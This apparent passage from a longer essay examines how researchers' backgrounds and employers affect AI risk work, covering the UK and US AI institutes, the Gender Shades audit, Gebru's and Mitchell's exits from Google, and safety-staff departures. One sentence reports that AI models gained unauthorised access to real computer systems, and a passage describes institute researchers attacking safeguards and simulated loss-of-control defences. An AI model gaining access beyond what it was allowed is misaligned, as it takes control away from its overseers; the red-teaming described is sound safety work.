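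At the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, the demand for a new agenda also came before the change of leader. The institute had worked in areas such as health and the environment when the government pressed it to do more on defence. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, then announced her resignation, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025).

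These dates show only that Beaumont and de Zoete did not bring about the change of February 2025 by becoming directors. Ilott and his colleagues may still have influenced the government by privately recommending the new remit. People move easily between the institute and the government. Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and de Zoete helped create the institute from the prime minister's office three years before he became its director.

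### How the American remit changed

The American government was more open about its political reasons. NIST (2025) said that President Trump had directed the June 2025 reform and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had announced it. In a statement reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". It said that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although their systems would still have to be secure.

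The institute's new name may have been less settled than its policy. Shortly before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name kept the word "safety" and that a draft press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. At an event in May, Lutnick said that people needed somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that the government would not regulate it.

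The final list of tasks did include a more political one. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the institute would represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It would also develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Yet MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, described the reform as continuing the institute's core mission. Both descriptions can be accurate because the institute kept testing models and gained a diplomatic task that favoured the companies whose models it tested.

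Burns, Fall and Raman all took charge at least ten months after this reform, so none of them caused it as director. The institute's stated remit has stayed much the same under them. In 2025 it was to be industry's main contact in government for testing and for "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). His preference is a more likely explanation for the second new name than Raman's engineering career.

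The institute's work has changed more than its written remit. The Associated Press reported that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Possible explanations include the gap in leadership after Fall resigned in July, staff departures, the small budget and instructions from the White House.

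The last explanation is plausible because the White House had become more involved. According to a report in The Information, which Reuters summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, around April 2026 to help manage the institute. Three of the institute's senior officials would also move to the White House and answer to the two men, the report said. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reports that by late November Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was due to take temporary charge of the cyber office as well. Clayton was previously a federal prosecutor in New York and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator.

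Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House would politicise the institute's decisions and that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was due to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That might justify moving the officials, but it doesn't address the worry about suppressed findings, which is harder to dismiss because the institute has stopped publishing.

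### What leaders can still decide

Governments can also limit which models an institute in another country can test, whatever its leaders' backgrounds. In autumn 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But he acknowledged that no country can count on permanent access to another's technology.

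Senior researchers have real influence within those limits. In *Reflections on AISI*, published in 2026 as he prepared to leave, Irving describes starting a team on safety cases soon after he arrived. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute later split the team into several because different risks needed different work. Where companies already had defences, such as safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons, its researchers could try to break them. No company had defences against loss of control when the work began, so one group of researchers simulated them and another attacked them. Ministers might approve such a programme, but designing it probably required technical training.

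Irving also describes from experience how an employer can affect a researcher's judgement. While at DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, because companies have the most capable models and the most computing power. After two years in government he called this "a bad take". He now thinks company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they concentrate on work only a company can do, and partly because of culture and groupthink.

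Irving's account is useful because his gender, race and early training stayed the same between the two jobs, while his employer and his view of safety research changed. But it is only one case, and AI changed a great deal in those two years. He was also about to start an independent research organisation, which gave him a reason to think well of independent research.

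## The 2018 audit of face-analysis software

In *Gender Shades*, the computer scientists Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) reported that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph had error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Joy Buolamwini began the work after similar software failed to detect her own face, so the audit is a good case for testing whether an investigator's background affects what she studies. Her experience largely explains why she asked the question, but it explains less of the method. Government researchers had also reported related faults years earlier.

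### How Buolamwini came to the question

Buolamwini, who is Black, had a computer science degree when she became a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In an essay for Google Arts & Culture, she describes building a mirror in 2015 that laid an animal's face over the viewer's reflection. The mirror used software to track the viewer's face, but the software kept losing hers. One night she put on a white Halloween mask, and the software tracked it. When she took the mask off, it lost her again, although it found her lighter-skinned colleagues almost instantly.

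The same software caused trouble in her next project, which let people paint a wall by moving their faces. MIT News reports that the team, though ethnically diverse, had to work around the fault by having a lighter-skinned member demonstrate the device in public.

Buolamwini had already encountered the problem in the early 2010s and assumed that someone would soon fix it, according to Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI*. She writes that it did not seem urgent until she read a 2016 Georgetown Law report, which found that American police could search face-recognition networks covering more than 117 million adults, with systems that nobody had audited for accuracy. She then told the story of the mask in a TED talk. In case anyone checked her claims, she ran her photograph from the talk through several companies' software. Most of the programs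 found no face, and the rest labelled her male.

Because of her background, she had made this observation several times, but she began researching it only after she learned how police were using the technology.

### How the audit worked

Researchers usually test face software on a standard set of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces in two such sets and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of the other. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

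They built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin towards the light or dark end of the range. The portraits were also easy for the software to analyse, because most people faced the camera in fairly even light.

The two researchers sorted faces by skin type instead of race, since people in one racial category can have very different skin and the categories vary between countries. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including both researchers, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The labellers judged gender from names, titles and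 appearance. They used only two gender categories because the products did, so the audit did not test how the software treats non-binary people.

In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the software assigned to the wrong gender.

| Group | Share of all faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
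|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The table describes the group figures as the share of actual women whom the software called men, because they average out to the overall figure only under that definition. Buolamwini and Gebru call this error rate one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of the software's "female" answers that were wrong.

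Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm when "Gender Shades" was published. Microsoft's software had the lowest overall error rate of the products tested, which a sceptic might find suspicious. But "Gender Shades" named Microsoft and reported that its software misclassified the gender of about a fifth of darker-skinned women.

### What the average hid

Microsoft's software classified 93.7% of the faces correctly. About 56 of its roughly 80 mistakes were on the 271 or so darker-skinned women, and none were on the 385 or so lighter-skinned men. A buyer who knew only the overall accuracy would have expected about 17 mistakes on the darker-skinned women.

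Splitting the results by one trait at a time helps, but can still mislead. Face++ was wrong most often about darker-skinned women, but its 16.5% error rate for all darker-skinned people suggests a general problem with dark skin. Nearly all of those mistakes were on women, since the rate for darker-skinned men was only 0.7%. The rate for lighter-skinned women was 6%, so gender alone doesn't explain the mistakes either.

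The overall error rate also depends on who is in the photographs. If the photographs had contained the same mix of faces as IJB-A, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, even with the same error rate for each of the four groups.

There is good evidence that poor photographs were not the main cause of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and no one else in it. However, the group had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few for a precise comparison.

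The audit did not establish the cause, but suggested that dark skin might go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told Congress that the error rate reached 47% for women with the skin types associated with blackness, close to the 50% that random guessing would have produced.

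### The follow-up test

In December 2017 the auditors sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name the companies. The names became public in February 2018. Security researchers similarly tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it, so that the maker has time to fix it.

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software, Rekognition, to police, and the small company Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

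| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three original companies had released new versions, each of which improved most on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's and Megvii's updates came out a day apart, about six months after the companies received the paper. This timing fits the idea that competition pushed them to act.

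The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence that public naming caused the improvement. Nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. The researchers also did not pick them at random. It is safer to conclude that the fault was fixable, since Microsoft almost removed it in little more than a year. This conclusion still needs some caution, because the paper described the test in enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune its software to those portraits.

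### Amazon's objections

Amazon Web Services responded in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It mainly objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates general traits such as gender or whether someone is smiling, instead of facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person and is what police use. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same point in its *Note to Press* (2019) and complained that news articles had linked the result to policing without evidence.

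Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product probably has bias in its others and should check them all, according to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. Her suspicion was reasonable, but the audit had not tested it.

NIST tested recognition later in 2019, using 189 algorithms from across the industry. It looked at false positives, in which software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. In one-to-one matching, these were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and often most common for African American women. The results support Buolamwini's suspicion about the industry but do not settle the argument about Rekognition, which Amazon said could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere because it ran only on Amazon's own cloud.

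Amazon also complained that the paper did not give its confidence threshold, the score below which a user ignores the software's answer. The auditors had accepted whichever gender scored higher. The threshold can greatly affect the measured error rate. IBM ran its own version of the test, counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17%.

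But a strict confidence threshold can also hide a fault. In the 2018 audit, IBM's software gave very high confidence scores for lighter-skinned people and often lower ones for darker-skinned women. Discarding low-confidence answers would therefore reduce the error rate but leave a larger share of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned people without an answer.

Amazon's third objection was that the researchers had tested an old version of Rekognition, from before Amazon improved it in November 2018. That is a fair criticism of anyone who used the August result to describe the product in January 2019, but it does not make the result wrong. Amazon said its own test, on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy. But Amazon grouped people by ethnicity, not skin type, so the groups could have included few people with very dark skin.

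The error rates from the two audits are a poor guide to the accuracy of products on sale in 2026. Amazon, Kairos and the three original companies all updated their software in 2018, and IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police that summer, at least for a time, after large protests for racial equality.

### What earlier researchers had found

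Klare, Burge and colleagues found demographic differences in face software six years before Buolamwini and Gebru did. In *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), they tested six recognition algorithms on 102,942 police photographs from a Florida county. All three commercial algorithms did worst on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. The researchers worked for the FBI, Michigan State University and two organisations that do research for the government, and the office of the US director of national intelligence funded them.

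Earlier researchers had also found that accuracy varied with demographics. A NIST test found in 2002 that commercial products recognised women less accurately than men. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues found in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (2012) that accuracy varied with the racial makeup of the group from which the software had to pick out a face.

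This history counts against the simplest version of standpoint theory, in which the people a system fails notice the problem before the experts do. Government researchers had published the general finding well before Buolamwini put on the mask, and she and Gebru cited it.

In the earlier study, Klare and colleagues tested one trait at a time, so they did not report a result for Black women. They named the three commercial products but did not say which result belonged to which. Even algorithms that learn nothing from training data did worse on women, so the researchers concluded that women were inherently harder to recognise, perhaps because make-up changes a face from one photograph to the next. They suggested that a police analyst could choose an algorithm trained on people of the suspect's own group. Buolamwini used their results in her testimony, but she asked Congress to stop police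 from adopting the technology until there were rules for it.

Employer and funder explain that difference in remedy better than demographic background does. A team with an FBI member and intelligence funding had good reason to look for ways to improve police searches, whatever its members' gender or race.

### How much background explains

The 2018 audit added combined categories, named products and far more publicity. Buolamwini's background probably contributed to each of them, but to different degrees.

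Combining gender with skin type is an obvious step for a dark-skinned woman whom software has just labelled male. Anyone who had read the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw could also have thought of it, since she argued in 1989 that looking at race and sex separately misses discrimination against Black women. The case fits standpoint theory rather well, because Klare and colleagues had the race and gender of everyone in their photographs and could have reported the combined results, but did not.

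The decision to name the companies probably had more to do with professional circumstances. The companies sold access to their software online, so a graduate student could test it as an ordinary customer. She also had no government client who might want to stay on good terms with the suppliers. But the researchers' employers cannot fully explain the decision, because Gebru helped to name the company that employed her.

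Background may have mattered most for publicity. Buolamwini counts more than 230 articles about the findings in over 35 countries, and the paper had more than 3,400 citations after five years. Both figures come from *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page by the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded. The story of the white mask made a technical result easy to understand, and the engineers of 2012 had no similar story. But the video and website that the auditors released may also have drawn attention, as may public concern about face recognition, which had grown since 2012.

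The companies' responses are harder to link to her background. IBM worked with Buolamwini and drew on the exchange for a new database of a million faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Amazon called her work misleading. Buolamwini led both exchanges, so her gender and race alone cannot explain the difference. Amazon may still have treated her less fairly than it would have treated a white man with the same results, but there is no such case to compare with hers. About 45 researchers from universities and industry supported her and urged Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports. Some worked for companies that build AI, including Amazon's competitors.

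Kairos is a small test of whether a builder's background prevents this kind of fault. Its founder said the issue affected him personally as a minority founder in the face-recognition business. In August 2018, months after he responded to the first audit, his company's software still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Kairos announced an update that October.

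## The departure of two Google ethics researchers, and later warnings from staff who left

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2018 face-analysis audit, later led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Both women lost their jobs within three months, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about a different danger, the company thanked him. Some writers attribute the difference in treatment to gender and race. They may be partly right, but Hinton was also far more senior, and he praised Google as he left.

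### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper claimed

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to appear. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether such models could be too big and made four main arguments.

One concern in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was the environmental damage from training large language models. The paper cited an estimate that a single training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It argued that people in the Maldives, which may be largely under water by 2100, would bear some of the damage even though nobody was building similar models in their language.

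Another was that a huge sample of the web does not represent humanity. The text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages linked on Reddit, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the sample even narrower. The makers of one dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which probably removed a lot of harmless writing by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can check a dataset too large to document, and proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

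They also argued that the race for bigger models wasted research effort. The models did well on tests of language understanding partly by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. Text contains only the form of language, so in their view a program trained on text alone has no access to meaning. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, had made this argument in earlier work, and it probably comes more from her discipline than from any author's gender or race.

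The paper's last argument explains its title. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers still assume that someone meant what the text says. Extremists could therefore use a model to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary supporters, and readers could miss a mistranslation because it is fluent. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

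### Google's objection and Gebru's exit

The subject was commercially sensitive. BERT, one of the models the paper discussed, helped to run Google's search engine.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told Google's policy and public relations staff about the project before she began writing. In November 2020 her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. She later learned that her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but not tell her who had written them.

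Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the team had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline. He wrote that Google required two weeks for review and that the team had submitted the paper without waiting for it. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Gebru may well have consulted widely and still missed the formal deadline, so the two accounts of the timing don't necessarily conflict. Dean's criticism of the paper's content is weaker. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft had 128 references and mentioned efforts to reduce models' size and cost and to measure their bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature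 review.

Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. She said that otherwise she would leave at a later date. She also told colleagues on a mailing list for women to stop writing diversity documents, because nobody was accountable for the results.

Google ended Gebru's employment while she was on holiday. Dean wrote that the company accepted her decision to resign, but Gebru said it had fired her. Google's action was closer to a dismissal than to accepting notice. She had asked to discuss her leaving date after her holiday, but Google ended her job at once over an email to colleagues, which it reportedly called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google's version still has some basis, because she had made a conditional offer to leave.

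In the same email, Gebru asked whether others received feedback this way or only "people like me". Le Roux's experience supports Gebru's suspicion that the review was unusual, but it can't show whether Google treated her differently because she was a Black woman or because she had criticised an important technology. Answering that would require comparing her case with that of a white male colleague who had written a similar paper.

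### The protest and Mitchell's dismissal

By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Her former team demanded that Megan Kacholia, the vice-president involved in the decision, stop managing them (Fortune, 2020). David Baker, an engineering director, resigned after 16 years at the company (Reuters, cited in AI News, 2021).

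Nine members of Congress wrote to Google about bias in language models, corporate influence over research and the company's lack of diversity, according to a report quoted in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*. The public radio station MTPR (2021) reported that a group of senators asked Google in June 2021 to investigate racial bias in its products and mentioned Gebru's firing.

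In February 2021 Google said it would start grading executives on diversity goals. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to NDTV, though he did not withdraw his criticism of the paper. Google fired Mitchell hours later.

Mitchell had been under investigation for five weeks. VentureBeat reports that shortly before the investigation began, she emailed Google, calling Gebru's firing a terrible decision. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of breaking its conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Its stated grounds did not involve the paper. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but it does not rule out that she broke the rules.

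The paper came out in March 2021 with four names on it. VentureBeat reported that Google had told members of the team to remove theirs. One of the four, "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", was evidently Mitchell. Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. A study of who investigates AI would miss these three contributors if it relied on the published author list.

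### Hinton, the OpenAI departures and Coxon

Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and was a vice-president and engineering fellow at Google, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He resigned in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. Fortune (2023) reports that he told an interviewer companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, and that he also worried about its effect on jobs. He also said Google had "acted very responsibly", according to WHDH. Dean, who had rejected Gebru's paper, praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs".

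Dean's statements about the two researchers differ less than Google's treatment of them. In December 2020, he had also called Gebru a respected researcher and predicted that she would do great work elsewhere.

Several people left OpenAI over safety in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team working on how to control AI smarter than people, resigned in May and wrote on X that safety had taken second place to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April and put his shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped such terms after journalists reported them. In July, five senators wrote to Altman about safety and the treatment of employees who raise concerns.

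Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote in a post that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post had more than 125 million views. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares that would have vested after six. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to win would make it do.

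Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him saying the chance is above 10% within a decade, while Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports his estimate as under 10%. The direct quotation is probably better evidence. When reporters asked Anthropic for comment, it referred them to a second post, in which Hubinger said that current models posed little risk of this kind.

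| Person and role | Risk named | Employer's response | Official action that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team | Bias, environmental costs and misleading text | Told her to retract the paper, then ended her employment | Letter from nine members of Congress, December 2020 |
| Margaret Mitchell, co-lead of the same team | The same | Fired her, citing conduct and security rules | Invitation to testify to a Senate subcommittee, 2024 |
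| Geoffrey Hinton, vice-president and engineering fellow at Google | Loss of control over AI, lost jobs | Thanked him | Unclear |
| Jan Leike, co-lead of a safety team at OpenAI | Too little work on controlling AI smarter than people | Thanked him and agreed there was more to do | Letter from five senators, July 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | Irresponsible development of highly capable AI | Put his shares at risk, then dropped the terms | The same letter |
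| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher at Anthropic | Human extinction | Referred reporters to a colleague's post | Unclear |

Governments were already working on AI policy in 2023 and 2026, so it is hard to credit any particular policy step to Hinton or Coxon. The letters to Google and OpenAI are easier to link to the departures because they dealt with how each company treated its staff.

### Whether people listened less to the women

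The best-known version of the complaint is a Rolling Stone article, republished by Rolling Stone India as *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). It argues that Gebru and other women had described the harms of AI years before, but much of the public began to worry only when famous men did. If listeners discounted the women's evidence because of who they were, this would be testimonial injustice.

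Rolling Stone asked Hinton about the risks in Gebru's paper. He replied that digital intelligence replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites this answer as evidence that the AI safety movement gives little weight to harm to Black people. But its quotation leaves out the end of Hinton's sentence, in which he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently.

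Gebru did receive public attention. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* lists her dismissal among the five most-covered news topics in AI ethics in 2020, and Time included her in its 2022 list of influential people, with a tribute by the scholar Safiya Noble. The complaint that the news was more about her job than her argument is easier to defend than the complaint that she was ignored, although members of Congress did include bias in language models among their three concerns.

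Fame and seniority are other possible explanations. Hinton had both, so journalists would probably have covered his resignation whatever he said. Coxon was not well known, and Scripps News calls him "relatively junior". It reports that his post gained attention after Hubinger, a more senior colleague, agreed with it. An unknown employee can evidently reach a huge audience, but support from a senior colleague may help a good deal.

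The kind of risk could also affect how people respond to a warning. Extinction would affect every listener, while a biased system mostly harms the groups it misjudges. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Silva also quotes, argued that other issues stop mattering once everyone is dead. Silva replies that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. If listeners care most about risks to themselves, their own background, rather than the speaker's, affects how they receive a finding, and a white man who warned about racial bias might get the same lukewarm response as Gebru.

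The technology also changed. In 2020, few people outside the field had used a large language model. By the time Coxon resigned, hundreds of millions had used chatbots, and both of his former employers had disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) describes his post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry, so earlier warnings had also prepared his audience.

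Criticism of the employer's product probably explains much of the difference between Gebru and Hinton. Her paper questioned a technology behind Google's search engine, and she wanted to publish it as a Google employee. Hinton wanted nothing from the company and spoke well of it. Leike and Coxon did criticise their employers, but only as they left, when their employers could no longer block a paper or dismiss them. Kokotajlo's case suggests that a company can also pressure a male critic when it has the means.

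Six cases are far too few to separate these explanations. Gender and the five rival explanations (fame, seniority, kind of risk, state of the technology and criticism of a product) make six factors. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and six people can represent at most six of them. Including race would double the number of combinations. These six departures also became famous, so they leave out anyone whose warning went unnoticed.

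The cases still rule out some broad claims, such as that only famous people are listened to or that the press ignored Gebru, but they don't show how much more attention a man would have received for the same warning.

### How the paper's claims have held up

The paper deserved more credit than it got only if its evidence was good. According to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022), Gebru and Mitchell wrote in 2022 that their work was "only more relevant", but they were hardly neutral judges of it. Later research supports some of the paper's claims and contradicts others.

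The claim about bias has held up well. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whom Silva cites, found that language models judged people who wrote in African American English more harshly, for instance by matching them with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but did not remove this hidden prejudice. That fits the warning that developers can miss a bias they do not know to test for.

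Bender and colleagues also warned that larger models more readily reveal personal information from their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) confirmed that larger models memorise more of their training text.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) calculated that the 284-tonne figure was 88 times too high for the Google project it was meant to describe. Dean co-wrote the paper, so Google had an interest in the answer, but it also had the real energy data. The correction came out after the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, so Gebru's team could not have cited it. It also concerns one procedure and is of little use for estimating the total energy use of the much larger models that followed.

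Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language. Leading developers now release new models several times a year, which makes this objection much weaker.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand anything. The paper stated that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. A board game is much simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that a program trained only on sequences can learn something about what produced them.

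The argument about meaning also applies less directly to current systems, many of which learn from images and from feedback on their answers as well as from text. One can still argue that this training doesn't produce understanding. The paper also suggested that building ever larger models might lead researchers "down the garden path", but those models have since made progress on difficult practical tasks, which counts against that suggestion.

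## What safety papers and ethics papers study

Gebru and Hinton warned about different dangers, and researchers who publish on AI risk are divided in a similar way. Two studies have measured this division in thousands of conference papers. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships, while Silva and Serena Oduro classified papers by topic. Both studies found a wide gap between AI safety and AI ethics, although part of it results from their own definitions. Neither study's main results include the authors' gender, race or nationality, so they cannot show that demographic background causes the gap.

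### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to check the 11,831 matching papers and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was safety or ethics.

The second step was necessary because the search returned many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model was more reliable. Two people each checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

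Roytburg and Miller also used the search terms to classify the papers. Papers containing only safety terms counted as purely safety, those containing only ethics terms as purely ethics, and those containing both as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers together. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

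Homophily is the share of links that connect members of the same group. In an invented network used to show the calculation, Ana, Ben and Chen work on safety, and Dee and Eli work on ethics.

| Link | Groups | Same group? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Safety, safety | Yes |
| Ana and Chen | Safety, safety | Yes |
| Ben and Chen | Safety, safety | Yes |
| Dee and Eli | Ethics, ethics | Yes |
| Chen and Dee | Safety, ethics | No |

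Four of the five links join members of the same group, so homophily is 80%. For safety alone it is 75%, because three of the four links that involve a safety author join two safety authors. For ethics alone it is 50%, because one of the two links that involve an ethics author joins two ethics authors. Both figures are below 80% because the link between Chen and Dee, which joins the two groups, is included in each group's figure but counted only once in the total.

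In the real network, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors were mixed, and they do not explain how they counted these people's links. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link was within safety, within ethics or between the two. This suggests that they either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left out the mixed authors, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of all authors. If they assigned each one to a side, many of the "exclusive" authors had worked on both.

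### Comparing the network with chance

Random links would sometimes join members of the same group. In the invented network, four of the ten possible pairs are in the same group, so random links would give a homophily of about 40%. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of random network, generating 1,000 of each. For the first kind, they kept the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. For the second, they kept each author's number of links but randomised whom the links joined. The real network had significantly higher homophily than either kind.

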